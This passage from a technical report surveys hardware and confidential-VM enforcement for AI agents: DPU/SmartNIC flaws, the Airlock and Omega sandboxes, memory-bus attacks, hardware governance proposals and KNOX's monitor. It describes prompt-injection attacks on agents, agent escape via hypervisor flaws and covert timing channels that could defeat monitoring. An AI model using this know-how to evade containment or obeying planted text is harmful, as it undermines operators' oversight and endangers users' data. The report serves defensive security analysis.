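An outsider can check only some of this. Anyone can read OpenShell's source code and test it. Sentry also produces signed telemetry and tamper-evident records, which an auditor could use to show that someone had later changed or deleted an entry. But these records do not prove that the card recorded every request or made the right decisions.

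## Security flaws found in SmartNICs and management processors

Sentry, Vault and Astra all assume that an intruder who controls the host cannot also take control of the card. An intruder who did could change the rules that the card applies and, on a card running Sentry, read decrypted prompts. NVIDIA has disclosed several flaws that might let an attacker on the host take over the card. Academic researchers have studied how far an intruder could get after taking over one of the programs on the card.

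### Programs that share a card

An operator may run several programs on one card, such as a router, a firewall, Argus and Sentry. Zhou, Wilkening and colleagues (2024), in *SmartNIC Security Isolation in the Cloud with S-NIC*, examined whether one such program (a "network function") could harm the others. They attacked two commercial cards, Marvell's LiquidIO and Netronome's Agilio. They did not own a BlueField, so they could judge its isolation only from its design.

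On LiquidIO, a malicious function could read and change other functions' memory. In one experiment it corrupted an address translator's packets, and in another it stole the patterns that a neighbouring function used to recognise attacks, which would help an intruder avoid detection. In LiquidIO's stricter mode, the card's Linux system can deny functions this direct access to memory, but nothing protects the functions from the Linux system itself.

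On Agilio, one function overloaded the internal bus, the shared link between the card's cores and memory. The card crashed and did not recover until the researchers switched its power off and on. If that card were a server's only route to the network, the server would lose its connection. Functions on Agilio also share encryption circuits, which creates a side channel, an indirect leak of information that lets one function detect whether others are encrypting data.

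Khalilov, Chrapek and colleagues found that tenants can slow one another down on "on-path" SmartNICs, whose programmable cores process packets as they pass through. BlueField's Arm cores are off that path, so the finding applies less directly to them.

Zhou and colleagues thought BlueField had the best isolation of any commercial SmartNIC they knew of. BlueField uses TrustZone, an Arm feature that divides a processor's software into a normal part and a more privileged secure part. TrustZone protects a function in the secure part from the normal part but not from the secure part's own operating system, and it does not prevent side channels through the memory bus.

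These findings leave out much of the hardware that companies now buy. The BlueField cards in the study have 4 to 16 Arm cores, so the findings do not cover the 64-core BlueField-4. The study did not examine Amazon's Nitro cards or those of Intel and AMD, and it excluded SmartNICs built on reprogrammable chips.

Their attacks also start from a program already on the card, so a tenant locked out of the Arm cores cannot launch them directly. An intruder might still get onto the card through a flaw in a program such as Tower, which has to read whatever the agents on the host send it. Weak isolation would then put Argus and the firewall at risk as well.

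### What stronger isolation would cost

Zhou and colleagues propose S-NIC, a chip design that in effect gives each function a private card. When a function starts, the hardware assigns it cores, accelerators and regions of memory, then locks the assignment so that neither the other functions nor the card's operating system can read its memory. Each function also gets its own part of the cache and fixed turns on the bus, so that its activity does not change the speed of the others, which could reveal what it is doing.

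The researchers estimated the extra hardware by adding it to a model of a four-core Arm processor, because card makers don't publish the sizes of their chips. It increased the chip's area by up to 8.89 percent and its power use by up to 11.45 percent. They simulated the effect on speed with six common functions, including a firewall and a load balancer:

| Functions sharing the card | Average slowdown | Slowdown in the worst 1 percent of cases |
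|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93% | 1.66% |
| 8 | 3.41% | 5.12% |
| 16 | 9.44% | 13.71% |

The S-NIC paper roughly estimates that a LiquidIO core costs $38.97 over three years, including electricity, and that S-NIC would raise this to at most $42.53. A host core costs $163.56, so moving work from the host to the card would still save about $121 per core with S-NIC, compared with about $125 without it.

S-NIC also prevents other functions from using an idle function's memory or cores, so an operator may need more hardware for the same work. It requires a new chip, so the owner of an existing card cannot add it with a software update. S-NIC also protects functions from the operator's own software on the card. This would suit a tenant who wanted to run a private firewall there, but an operator who installs cards to keep control of tenants has little reason to pay for that protection.

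### Flaws that a tenant could trigger

On 1 July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed two flaws in the command interface of its BlueField and ConnectX cards. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), a copy of NVIDIA's record for one of them, a user with access to a "virtual function" may be able to run any code on the card. A virtual function is a share of the card that a hypervisor gives to one virtual machine so that the machine's packets can bypass the hypervisor. An attacker might therefore need only to rent a virtual machine. The other flaw has the same description in *CVE-2025-23350* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

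Both flaws score 9.0 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, just high enough to be rated "critical". The score reflects an attack that is easy to carry out, needs few privileges and affects more than the flawed component.

Later that month NVIDIA disclosed another flaw with a score of 9.0, this time in Virtio-Net, software that makes a BlueField-3 look like a standard network device to a virtual machine. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports that attackers could use it to run code. According to an article with the same title on the cyber-risk site Rankiteo, a virtual machine user with few privileges could trigger it.

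The table lists these flaws with two earlier ones and a later one in NVIDIA's management software. The last column gives the first safe version in the newest release line.

| Published | Flaw | Severity | Boundary | Possible effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-23256 | High | Probably host to card | Change the card's configuration | 45.1020 |
| October 2025 | CVE-2025-23299 | Low or medium | Probably host to card | Run code | October 2025 update |
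| 1 July 2026 | CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351 | 9.0, critical | Tenant to card | Run code on the card | 46.3008 (for CVE-2025-23351) |
| 28 July 2026 | CVE-2026-65094 | 9.0, critical | Tenant to card | Run code | 25.10.6 |
| 22 September 2026 | CVE-2026-65113 | 9.8, critical | Network to management software | Gain access with a built-in credential | 2.0 |

An attacker could therefore exploit at least three of the five BlueField flaws from a virtual machine on the host, and probably all five from the host in some way. The two flaws from 2025 require a "local" attacker, which most naturally means someone on the host but could also mean someone logged in to the card's own Linux system. For the September flaw, the UAE Cyber Security Council describes an attacker with local access who gets the card to accept an unauthorised change to its configuration, which is close to what zero-trust mode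 is meant to prevent.

The October flaw shows how a severity score can mislead a cloud company. Cybersecurity Help's *Privilege escalation in NVIDIA Bluefield and ConnectX* (2025) rates it low, and Dell's *Security Update for NVIDIA Bluefield and ConnectX Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates it medium, probably in part because the attacker must already have a privileged account. That requirement is an obstacle on a company's own server, but a bare-metal tenant already has such an account.

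It is unclear how much an attacker running code on the card could do in each case. Code running in the firmware that controls the embedded switch could plausibly bypass the operator's rules without reaching the Arm cores. The July flaws also matter for Astra, which puts the back-end network's rules in ConnectX-9 adapters. NVIDIA's record lists most affected ConnectX cards by firmware version, not model, so it does not show whether the ConnectX-9 was affected.

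There is no public sign that anyone has used these flaws in an attack. In August 2026, OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) showed that the flaw was not on the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Rankiteo reports that NVIDIA itself found the Virtio-Net flaw. Still, an operator who claims that a card is independent of the host's administrator should be able to name the card's firmware version, because the claim may be false on older versions.

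The problem also predates 2025. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2023) describes a BlueField flaw that a "restricted host" could exploit, which suggests that limiting the host's rights over the card was not enough protection. None of this shows that BlueField is less secure than Nitro, because NVIDIA has to tell customers about flaws so that they can install the updates, whereas AWS can update its own cards.

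### The precedent of management controllers

Long before DPUs, servers had a separate, privileged processor called a baseboard management controller. It lets an administrator switch a server on and off, install its software and repair it remotely. The controller runs its own operating system and keeps working when the host is off, so security software on the host usually cannot monitor it.

Many manufacturers use MegaRAC, controller firmware from AMI. In June 2025, CISA added a MegaRAC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, to its list of exploited flaws. The flaw let an attacker who could reach the controller over the network bypass the login and take control of the server. The host's passwords and firewall did not help, because the attacker did not have to go through the host.

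The same could happen to a DPU. A BlueField card also runs a full operating system that the host's security software cannot inspect, and operators manage it over a separate network. Each card has its own baseboard management controller, which NVIDIA's deployment software uses to install everything else. In January 2024, NVIDIA published a bulletin about a high-severity flaw in this controller on BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 cards. Operators should therefore keep the management network closed to tenants and the internet as far as possible.

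The management software needs protection too. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes 14 flaws in NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller, a program that automates the management of bare-metal servers. The worst, with a severity score of 9.8, was a credential written into the program's code. Zero-trust mode would not protect against an intruder who took over such software, because the attack would come from the operator's side.

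The comparison is inexact, and some of the differences favour DPUs. MegaRAC is in servers from many manufacturers, so one flaw exposed them all, while a flaw in BlueField's firmware affects only NVIDIA's customers. However, an operator can put the MegaRAC login that contained the flaw on a closed network, but can't isolate a DPU from a tenant in the same way, because the DPU has to accept packets and commands from the host constantly. Unlike most management controllers, a DPU is also in the path of the server's traffic. An intruder on the card could copy or alter that traffic without restarting the server or doing anything else the tenant might notice.

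### Getting a fix onto the card

Operators have to install new firmware on each card as flaws are fixed. NVIDIA fixed CVE-2025-23351 in its current BlueField firmware and in three older lines with long-term support, so operators could repair a card without moving to a new generation of software. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists version 43.3608 as the fix for the September 2025 flaw on the 2024 line, but a card with that version remained open to CVE-2025-23351 until it received version 43.8002 the following July.

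In zero-trust mode the tenant has to rely on the operator for these updates. The operator may rely on a server manufacturer, which adds delay. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025) dates one NVIDIA bulletin, for DOCA software on the host, to 15 July 2025. Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Dell security advisory (AV26-156)* (2026) dates Dell's own advisory to between 16 and 22 February 2026, about seven months later. In those months, an attacker who had read NVIDIA's bulletin could look for customers who were waiting for Dell's. Dell leaves updates for BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 cards to NVIDIA, so a company that updates its servers only through Dell could miss them.

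It can also be hard to tell how urgent an update is. NVIDIA's release notes for the BlueField-3 firmware that fixed the September 2025 flaw on the 2023 line recommend upgrading but mention only "security hardening enhancements". An administrator who had not seen the separate bulletin would not know that the update fixed a high-severity flaw.

Firmware and software updates sometimes fail. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* warns that upgrading a BlueField-3 between software generations may crash its operating system during startup, and gives no workaround. A firmware reset may also time out, which may force the operator to switch the whole server off and on. Operators therefore have good reason to postpone an update while the server is running a training job. NVIDIA's *Bug Fixes History* includes a bug that recorded a failed firmware update as a routine message instead of an error, so an operator who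 looked only for errors could believe that a vulnerable card had been patched.

Secure Boot checks firmware signatures at restart, so it should reject firmware that has been altered. It does not stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in signed firmware while it is running, and NVIDIA had presumably signed every vulnerable version in the table. One known problem also deletes some of the keys that Secure Boot uses, and the operator has to reinstall them.

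Attestation is more useful for finding cards that missed an update. An operator can use it to check every card's firmware version and keep tenants off outdated cards. It might not reveal an intruder who took over a running card without changing its stored firmware. Attestation software can also have bugs. NVIDIA has fixed one that made BlueField-3 report an incorrect version for one entry in its statement.

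### A network card with less to go wrong

These measures all deal with flaws already in the code. Another approach is to put so little code on the card that researchers can check it mathematically, as AWS did when it separated the Nitro Isolation Engine from its older hypervisor. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a SmartNIC built on a reprogrammable chip.

Their card helps several servers to cooperate even if some of them are under an attacker's control. Suppose three servers keep copies of a company's orders. A compromised server might tell the second to ship an order and the third to cancel it, leaving the copies in disagreement. TNIC makes such lies detectable:

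1. The operator gives each card an identity and secret keys that the hosts do not know.
2. When a host sends a message, its card adds the next number in a sequence. It then uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, the number and the card's identity.
3. The receiving card computes the code again and compares the two. It also checks that the number is the one it expected, and rejects the message if either check fails.
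4. A server can forward the message with its code, so that others can verify who originally sent it.

The compromised host cannot attach the same number and code to two different messages, because the card controls both. The two servers can therefore detect conflicting messages by comparing what they received. With these guarantees, a system needs three servers instead of the usual four to tolerate one that sends false messages, and five instead of seven to tolerate two.

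The TNIC paper uses Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to verify TNIC's protocols, including those for starting a card and proving its identity. This rules out certain mistakes in the design, but the circuit could still differ from the verified design. The proof also assumes that the manufacturer and supply chain are honest and that an attacker cannot physically tamper with the chip.

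TNIC is also faster than its main alternative, which runs the same checks in a protected area of each server's main processor. Giantsidi and colleagues measured delays three to five times shorter with TNIC, and up to six times as much work completed per second. Part of the advantage comes from the slowness of the alternative, since earlier researchers had found that such protected areas made networking four to eight times slower. The protected areas also depend on much more code than TNIC does, with at least 2 million lines in Intel's version by the researchers' count.

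TNIC is small partly because it does much less than a DPU. It can prove which server sent a message and in what order, but it doesn't restrict which messages a server may send. If a compromised host sends the same false message to everyone, TNIC will certify it. A card that also decrypts web requests, evaluates a company's policies and reads the host's memory needs far more code, and nobody has published a comparable proof for one.

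## Airlock: enforcement in a confidential virtual machine instead of a separate card

An operator can also keep enforcement software out of an intruder's reach without a separate card, by having the server's main processor isolate it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of this approach, which researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft built and presented in November. The prototype runs an AI agent and the software that polices it in separate confidential virtual machines, whose memory the host cannot read. If the design proves sound, an operator could get much of what NVIDIA promises for Sentry without buying a BlueField-4.

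### Two virtual machines and the channel between them

Airlock reuses NVIDIA's OpenShell, which ordinarily runs the agent's sandbox and its supervisor on the same host. An intruder who takes over that host's operating system therefore controls both. Airlock puts them on separate machines. The agent's machine holds the agent, its tools and a small process called the broker, which starts the agent and intercepts its network calls. The Airlock machine holds the supervisor, the policies, the real credentials and the log.

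The design depends on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a set of processor features for confidential virtual machines. Trusted firmware runs beneath both machines and decides which memory each can reach. Airlock extends this firmware so that the two machines can share a region of memory that the host cannot read. Before opening the region, the firmware checks that each machine's initial software matches the fingerprint the other machine requires. It also removes any memory that the agent's machine was sharing with the host. Neither the agent nor the host can undo this while the machines are running.

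The agent's machine has two virtual devices, one for connections and one for files, and software in the Airlock machine operates both. The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use independently. A DPU achieves complete mediation only if every cable runs through it, whereas Airlock relies on firmware to close the other paths.

### The route of a request

Suppose an agent that maintains billing software wants to ask a language model for its next step:

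1. The agent tries to open a connection to the model service. The broker intercepts the call and passes it through the shared memory to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor compares the destination and the type of web request with the user's policy. It treats everything from the broker as untrusted, because an intruder may have replaced the broker.
3. If the operator has switched on Airlock's audit log, the Airlock machine sends a record of the new connection to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries and never alters old ones. An encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger confirms the entry.
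4. The supervisor opens the connection from the Airlock machine's own network interface and, as in an ordinary OpenShell installation, inserts the real key to the model service.

File requests take a similar route. The agent's entire file system is a directory in the Airlock machine. When the agent opens a file, its operating system sends a request through the shared memory, and a policy engine on the other side allows or refuses it. The software that serves the file ignores links that lead outside the directory, so the agent cannot use a crafted path to reach the supervisor's own files.

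DOCA Vault cannot easily identify which program on a server is requesting a file. Airlock has a milder form of the same problem, because it relies on the agent's operating system to report which user account made each request, and an intruder who controls that system can falsify the report. The intruder might obtain any file that the policy lets any account in that virtual machine access. But the virtual machine contains only one agent's software, so an operator can write strict rules for the whole machine and lose little.

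### What has to work, and what the host can still do

Airlock removes the host's operating system and hypervisor from the trusted computing base, leaving the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, including a complete Linux kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues count about 12,600 lines of code that the prototype adds to existing software, only 629 of them in the firmware. These figures leave out the Linux kernel and OpenShell, so they greatly understate how much code has to be correct.

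Some of that code also has to read whatever a hostile agent sends. The file server is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, but by default existing code in the Linux kernel handles connections. A flaw in that kernel code could let an agent break into the Airlock machine. Most of the existing audit log would survive because Microsoft's ledger already holds copies. The intruder could delete the last few seconds' records of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and lookups of internet addresses, but could not hide any encrypted web connection that Airlock had already opened. After the break-in, Airlock could no longer enforce security, and its new records could not be trusted.

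The host still allocates memory and processor time, so it can keep the two machines from starting, slow them down or stop them. Airlock's guarantees don't cover this. If the host stops only the Airlock machine, the agent loses its files and connections, so the system fails closed. An auditor would also notice the gap in the log, which normally gets an entry every ten seconds even when the agent is idle.

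If the host cooperates with the agent, the agent could hide information in the values or timing of the exchanges its machine occasionally needs to have with the host about virtual devices. This would probably be a slow way to steal a database but could be enough for a password. The host may also be able to replace the contents of a disk with an older copy, unless the operator adds separate protection. The researchers tried ShieldFS, which provides such protection, and read speed on their test hardware fell from 112 to 14 megabytes a second. They attribute the drop to the hardware, which has no circuits for encryption.

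### Tests on a development board

No processor with CCA was on sale when the researchers built Airlock. They checked that it worked on an emulator and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a cheap development board on which software imitates the missing CCA features. Measurements on the board can therefore estimate the delay but cannot show that the isolation works. The paper bases its case for security on the design and reports no attempt to break out of the agent's machine.

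In the main test, the agent program OpenClaw carried out 12 tasks six times each, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet. In the baseline, OpenShell and the agent shared one virtual machine with three processor cores and 3 gigabytes of memory. Airlock had the same total but reserved one core and 1 gigabyte for enforcement.

| Average per task | One machine | Airlock | Airlock with audit log |
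|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds | 95.0 seconds |
| Time for local work | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds | |

Local work took a third longer with Airlock, but the user would hardly notice because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. The total times are also noisy. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4 percent faster with Airlock, apparently because the agent happened to take fewer steps. Nobody checked whether the agent's answers were correct.

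In more specialised tests, moving large amounts of data between the two machines was 51 to 70 percent slower than moving it between two programs in one machine. Most file operations were at most 14 percent slower, but when a program waited for each small write to reach the disk before continuing, each write took two and a half times as long. These slowdowns will seldom affect an agent that exchanges text with a model, but they might affect one that copies large datasets.

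Abdollahi and colleagues expect real CCA hardware to be faster. They name NVIDIA's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt as suitable processors, so a buyer who adopts Airlock to avoid depending on NVIDIA's cards could instead depend on NVIDIA's processors. Versions for AMD and Intel processors would need cooperation from those companies, and the researchers consider the AMD version harder.

### Omega: many agents in one confidential machine

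Airlock needs two virtual machines for each agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, which puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine and separates them with the privilege levels of AMD's SEV-SNP. A small monitor runs at the most privileged level, the enforcement software one level down and the agents below that. The language model runs on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in confidential mode, so the cloud company cannot read prompts there either.

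Omega's policies list what an agent may do, and the system refuses everything else. A rule can name the services an agent may contact, the functions it may call there and the values it may supply. It can also limit the number of calls or require the user's approval. Omega translates these rules into the language of Open Policy Agent, the program that Sentry's proxy reportedly also uses. For a shopping agent, the policy might allow one purchase per task. If planted text then told the agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs, the system would refuse the second purchase.

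Bodea and colleagues tested the rules with a modified version of MCP-SecBench, a collection of attacks on agents that use outside tools. They covered five kinds of attack, including data theft and repeated purchases, with 20 prompts for each. The attacks succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time without a policy and never with one. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the policies that block them, so the result shows that Omega reliably applies a suitable rule, but not that an operator would have thought of the rule beforehand. For one kind of attack, the zero success rate holds only if the user notices the altered request and declines it.

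Models sometimes failed the task even when Omega blocked the attack. The best of three models made the correct tool call for 99 percent of prompts in normal conditions. With planted text, it did so for 71.2 percent of prompts, or 81 percent when Omega enforced a policy. Each check added about 40 milliseconds to the 1.67 seconds that the model needed to respond.

The prototype runs on AMD and NVIDIA hardware, but Bodea and colleagues evaluated it without the privilege levels or the verified startup sequence. The version they tested therefore lacked the part of Omega that is supposed to keep a hostile agent away from the policy software. They separately estimated the overhead of switching between privilege levels and found it negligible.

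### Airlock and a DPU against the same attackers

The table assumes that both systems work as designed and that the operator has locked the host out of the DPU.

| Attacker | Rules on a DPU | Rules in Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised agent | Hold for traffic that crosses the card | Hold for all files and connections |
| Compromised host | Hold for the server as a whole, less reliably for one agent | Hold for the agent, but not for the host's own traffic |
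| Hostile operator | The operator can rewrite them | The operator cannot rewrite them with software alone |
| Physical access | An intruder can replace the card | Outside Airlock's guarantees |

Airlock is better than a card at identifying which agent sent a request, which helps when an agent is compromised. Each agent has its own channel to its own supervisor, while a card has to infer from the host's memory which program sent the request. The real credentials are also safer, since the supervisor holds them in protected memory and not in the ordinary memory of a host that an intruder might take over. Neither system prevents a harmful action that the policy allows.

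A DPU contains the host better than Airlock does. Airlock restricts what leaves the agent's virtual machine, but the host beneath it may have other network connections. An agent that escaped to the host through a hypervisor flaw could use those connections, though it would still lack the credentials in the Airlock machine. If the server's only network connection ran through a DPU, the card's rules would apply to the escaped agent too. The DPU's advantage is even clearer on a bare-metal server, where a tenant has full control and can choose not to run Airlock at all.

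These strengths can be combined. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest moving Airlock's checks to a DPU in future, with a protected connection between the card and the agent's virtual machine. The card would restrict what the host can do and free its processor cores, while the processor would stop the host from accessing the agent's memory.

Airlock differs most from a DPU in who controls the rules. A cloud company can change the rules on its own DPUs, but a customer who uses Airlock chooses the policy and, before handing over any credentials, can check by attestation that the right software started. The customer still has to trust whoever makes the processor and its firmware. On a Cobalt server in Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft would supply the processor, the cloud and the audit ledger.

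### Reading protected memory from the outside

The operator of a data centre also has physical access to its servers. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, in which an attacker places a device between a server's processor and its memory. The data passing through are encrypted, but the same content stored in the same place can produce the same encrypted value, so an attacker who watches for long enough may be able to work out some of it. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory, whereas TEE.fail works with DDR5 and so affects confidential virtual machines on current AMD and Intel servers.

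Attacks do the most harm when they expose the keys behind attestation. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail can extract the key that certifies a server using TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. Someone with that key could make an unprotected machine appear genuine, and the customer would send it real secrets. NVIDIA's graphics processors rely on the same virtual machines as their trust anchor, and the TEE.fail researchers say their attack breaks those processors' attestation too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* itself describes an attack on AMD's older Milan processors that extracts a root attestation secret with software alone, so physical access is not always necessary.

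Neither manufacturer treats the physical attacks as a fault in its product. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no countermeasures because SEV-SNP was not designed to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise leaves the company's position unchanged. The Hacker News (2025) reported no sign that anyone had used the TEE.fail attack outside research. It added that the researchers recommend software defences but expect them to be expensive.

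The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers or a dishonest administrator working remotely, but it offers little to one who distrusts the company that owns the building. Nobody has shown these attacks on an Arm CCA processor, but Airlock also excludes physical attacks from its guarantees.

### Rules that the owner cannot change

In the cases so far, the owner of the machine has either set the policy or rented the machine to someone who did. Sometimes an outsider needs assurance that the owner will follow a rule. For example, a government might want to know that a company or a rival state has not trained a model above an agreed size. A DPU can't provide that assurance, because its owner can reconfigure it with ordinary commands.

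*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", through which all the chip's data and instructions would pass. The processor could sign statements about what the chip had done, or block work that broke a rule. The power to change the rules could belong to the owner alone or to a group of states that all have to agree. To stop an owner from ignoring new rules, the processor could shut down the chip unless it received regular updates, for example every few months. If sensors detected someone opening the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could also destroy the chip.

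The second part of the proposal, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers replacing a server's network card with a guarantee processor, an idea it takes from Amazon's Nitro cards. This processor would be easier to add to existing servers than a new part inside each chip, but it would have access to much less of the chips' traffic. An H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips over NVLink, compared with 128 gigabytes a second over the PCIe link that leads to the wider network.

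The enclosure is probably the hardest part to build. It must release as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and technicians cannot open it for repairs without weakening the guarantee. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes that attackers with a state's resources can probably defeat the best enclosures available, and states are among the owners the scheme is meant to bind. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that even if a processor detects an AI model searching for software flaws, it cannot determine whether the owner means to repair or exploit them, and that a state with its own chip factories could make chips without the device.

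This is a proposal. Petrie and colleagues say the guarantee processor and the methods for verifying what a chip has done still need research. They expect early versions to rely on locks, seals and cameras.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a more limited system, which exists as a prototype. It is meant to let regulators check how a company's agent behaves before it goes on sale, without the company revealing the model. The company runs the agent in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor, with the model on an H100. For each task, a planning model writes the expected sequence of tool calls. A monitor then compares every action with that plan, blocks deviations and adds the result to a record that the hardware signs. Several regulators can verify the same record without trusting the company or one another.

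In tests with simulated tools, the monitor blocked every attempt to depart from the planned tool calls and added less than 1 percent to the running time. It was less reliable when a language model had to judge whether sharing personal data was legal. It stopped all illegal disclosures by agents built on two of the three models tested, but only 81.8 percent of those by agents built on the third. It also blocked 4 to 10 percent of legal disclosures.

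KNOX only partly constrains the owner. The company cannot edit the signed record afterwards, and KNOX's security does not depend on the host's operating system being trustworthy. But Duddu and colleagues analyse an attacker who plants text in outside sources, not a company trying to deceive its regulator. Such a company could behave well in the test and then sell a differently configured agent. It could also attack its own server's memory, since it may own the building. Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks and write that KNOX's protections would apply once manufacturers have defended against them, which neither AMD nor Intel has committed to doing.

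## Moving a policy from one vendor's card to another

Airlock is one way to avoid depending on NVIDIA's cards. Another is to keep enforcement on a card but buy the card from a different company. Suppose an operator runs an agent gateway, a proxy that every request from its AI agents must pass through, on BlueField cards. Like Sentry, the gateway uses Open Policy Agent for its rules and Envoy for web requests, while Argus identifies programs on the host and Vault controls files. The operator now wants the same protection on a card from AMD, Intel or Marvell.

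| Layer | Does it move? | Work for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rules | Unchanged, except rules that use Argus's findings | Replace those rules |
| Proxy configuration | Mostly unchanged | Translate NVIDIA's additions and find new acceleration code |
| Orchestration | Needs rewriting | Replace NVIDIA's deployment files and tools |
| Packet-processing code | Mostly needs rewriting | Use another vendor's software kit or a common interface |
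| Memory introspection | No apparent equivalent | Monitor from inside the host or virtual machine |
| File controls | No apparent equivalent | Rely on the file server's permissions |
| Attestation keys | Cannot move | Register the new cards' keys |
| Audit records | Old records remain readable, new ones differ | Keep the old verification keys and convert formats |

### Rules and the facts they need

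Open Policy Agent (OPA) is ordinary open-source software, so a rule that lets the billing agent use one particular model will produce the same decision on any card that runs OPA. But a rule needs facts about each request, some of which come from Argus.

If the new card cannot identify programs, a rule that refuses requests from programs on a blocklist may never match, and the gateway will let those requests through without reporting an error. A rule that allows only approved programs would probably refuse everything, which the operator would notice within minutes. Before the move, the operator should therefore list every fact the rules use and check that something on the new card supplies it.

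Envoy's routes and filters should also move with little change, because the other vendors' cards have processors that can run Envoy. Settings that NVIDIA added for its own proxy, Tower, would need translating.

### Full speed needs code for one vendor's card

Standard Envoy encrypts and decrypts traffic in software on the card's Arm cores. Tetrate's *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField* describes how the company changed Envoy to use BlueField-3's encryption circuits. The company started from a version of Envoy that uses OpenSSL instead of the standard version's encryption library. It then switched on kernel TLS, a Linux feature that takes over encrypting data once a connection is open. The kernel passes that work to the card's circuits.

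On one core, throughput for 5-megabyte responses rose from 6.6 to 13.6 gigabits per second. The gain was small for responses below about 500 kilobytes. It was only 11 percent when Envoy inspected the contents of 1-megabyte messages, because the inspection still ran in software. With all 16 cores, most configurations gained 19 to 22 percent, but the test network had reached its limit of about 77 gigabits per second. Operators did not have to change their Envoy configuration to get these gains, which the vendor measured itself.

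Marvell's *Envoy Acceleration on OCTEON* describes a version of Envoy that speeds up a different part of the work, the handshake, which is the exchange of keys that opens an encrypted connection. Envoy sends the calculation to the card's circuits through an extension called a private key provider, and serves other requests while it waits for the result. An operator who moved from Tetrate's build to Marvell's would keep the routes and filters but replace the code beneath them. The new card would open connections faster but might send large files more slowly.

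The loss may be modest for an agent gateway, because 500 kilobytes is roughly 80,000 words of English, more than most agents put in one request. But Tetrate's version used 37 percent less processor time than standard Envoy to serve 100-kilobyte responses at the same rate. Without that acceleration, an operator would need about 1.6 times as much processor time for the same work.

### Packet code and SONiC-DASH

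The rules in the card's switching hardware are harder to move than the proxy. If the operator wrote them for Open vSwitch, an open-source virtual switch, they may still work after the move, because NetDevConf's *DPU Operator* describes a Marvell design that uses the same switch. Code that calls NVIDIA's DOCA software directly has to be rewritten.

*Offloading Cloud Network Services at Production Scale with SONiC DASH SmartSwitch* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft moved Azure's network functions between kinds of hardware several times over a decade. It reports that vendors' software kits did not interoperate and that a major release took 6 to 12 months. For one generation of hardware, the card vendor's team wrote the services, so Microsoft could not always tell exactly what the services did. One service had to change a "Region" field in each packet before checking the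 packet against the access rules, and the vendor's documentation did not make this clear. An engineer who rebuilt that service from the documentation could have produced rules that looked identical but behaved differently.

Microsoft addressed this with DASH, an extension of SONiC, the open-source operating system that Microsoft runs on network switches. DASH defines 13 processing stages in a fixed order. One checks whether a packet belongs to a known connection, and two others apply access rules, so an operator can keep its own rules separate from a customer's. An operator can fill in the tables and adjust certain settings but cannot add a new kind of stage. This restriction makes it practical for different vendors to build the same pipeline in hardware.

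DASH defines the pipeline's behaviour with a program in P4, a language for packet processing. Vendors may build their hardware however they like, provided that it behaves like the program. Engineers can run the program on an ordinary computer and write tests before any hardware arrives, then run the same tests on each vendor's product. An operator moving an agent gateway could copy this method by collecting requests with known correct outcomes and replaying them on both cards.

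Wu and colleagues tested a Cisco switch containing eight AMD Pensando cards. It handled 1.53 terabits per second and opened 19.2 million connections per second. A switch from a second, unnamed vendor also met Microsoft's performance targets. It opened more connections (23.2 million per second) but processed fewer packets (291 million per second, against 391 million for the Cisco switch), though the test conditions may have differed. Microsoft estimates that the common specification has saved it about 144 work-weeks of software development.

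A shared specification has not removed every difference between vendors. In September 2025, the DASH Workgroup (2025) had to ask all its vendors how each had implemented the same lookup. Later that month, it planned to fix an upgrade problem on NVIDIA's hardware partly by keeping a vendor-specific change.

DASH also covers only part of what the gateway does. It works on addresses, ports and connections, so it cannot apply the gateway's rules about the content of requests. Microsoft's cards are in a network switch rather than in the servers, so they have no direct link to a host's memory and could not replace Argus.

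### OPI and the Kubernetes DPU Operator

The Open Programmable Infrastructure project (OPI) aims at a wider set of tasks, with common interfaces for finding cards, installing and updating their software, configuring networks and storage, and collecting measurements. Software called a bridge translates a common command into one that a particular card accepts. SNIA's *Open Programmable Infrastructure Project Intro* (2023) lists bridges for NVIDIA and Marvell and includes a basic firewall among the project's early uses.

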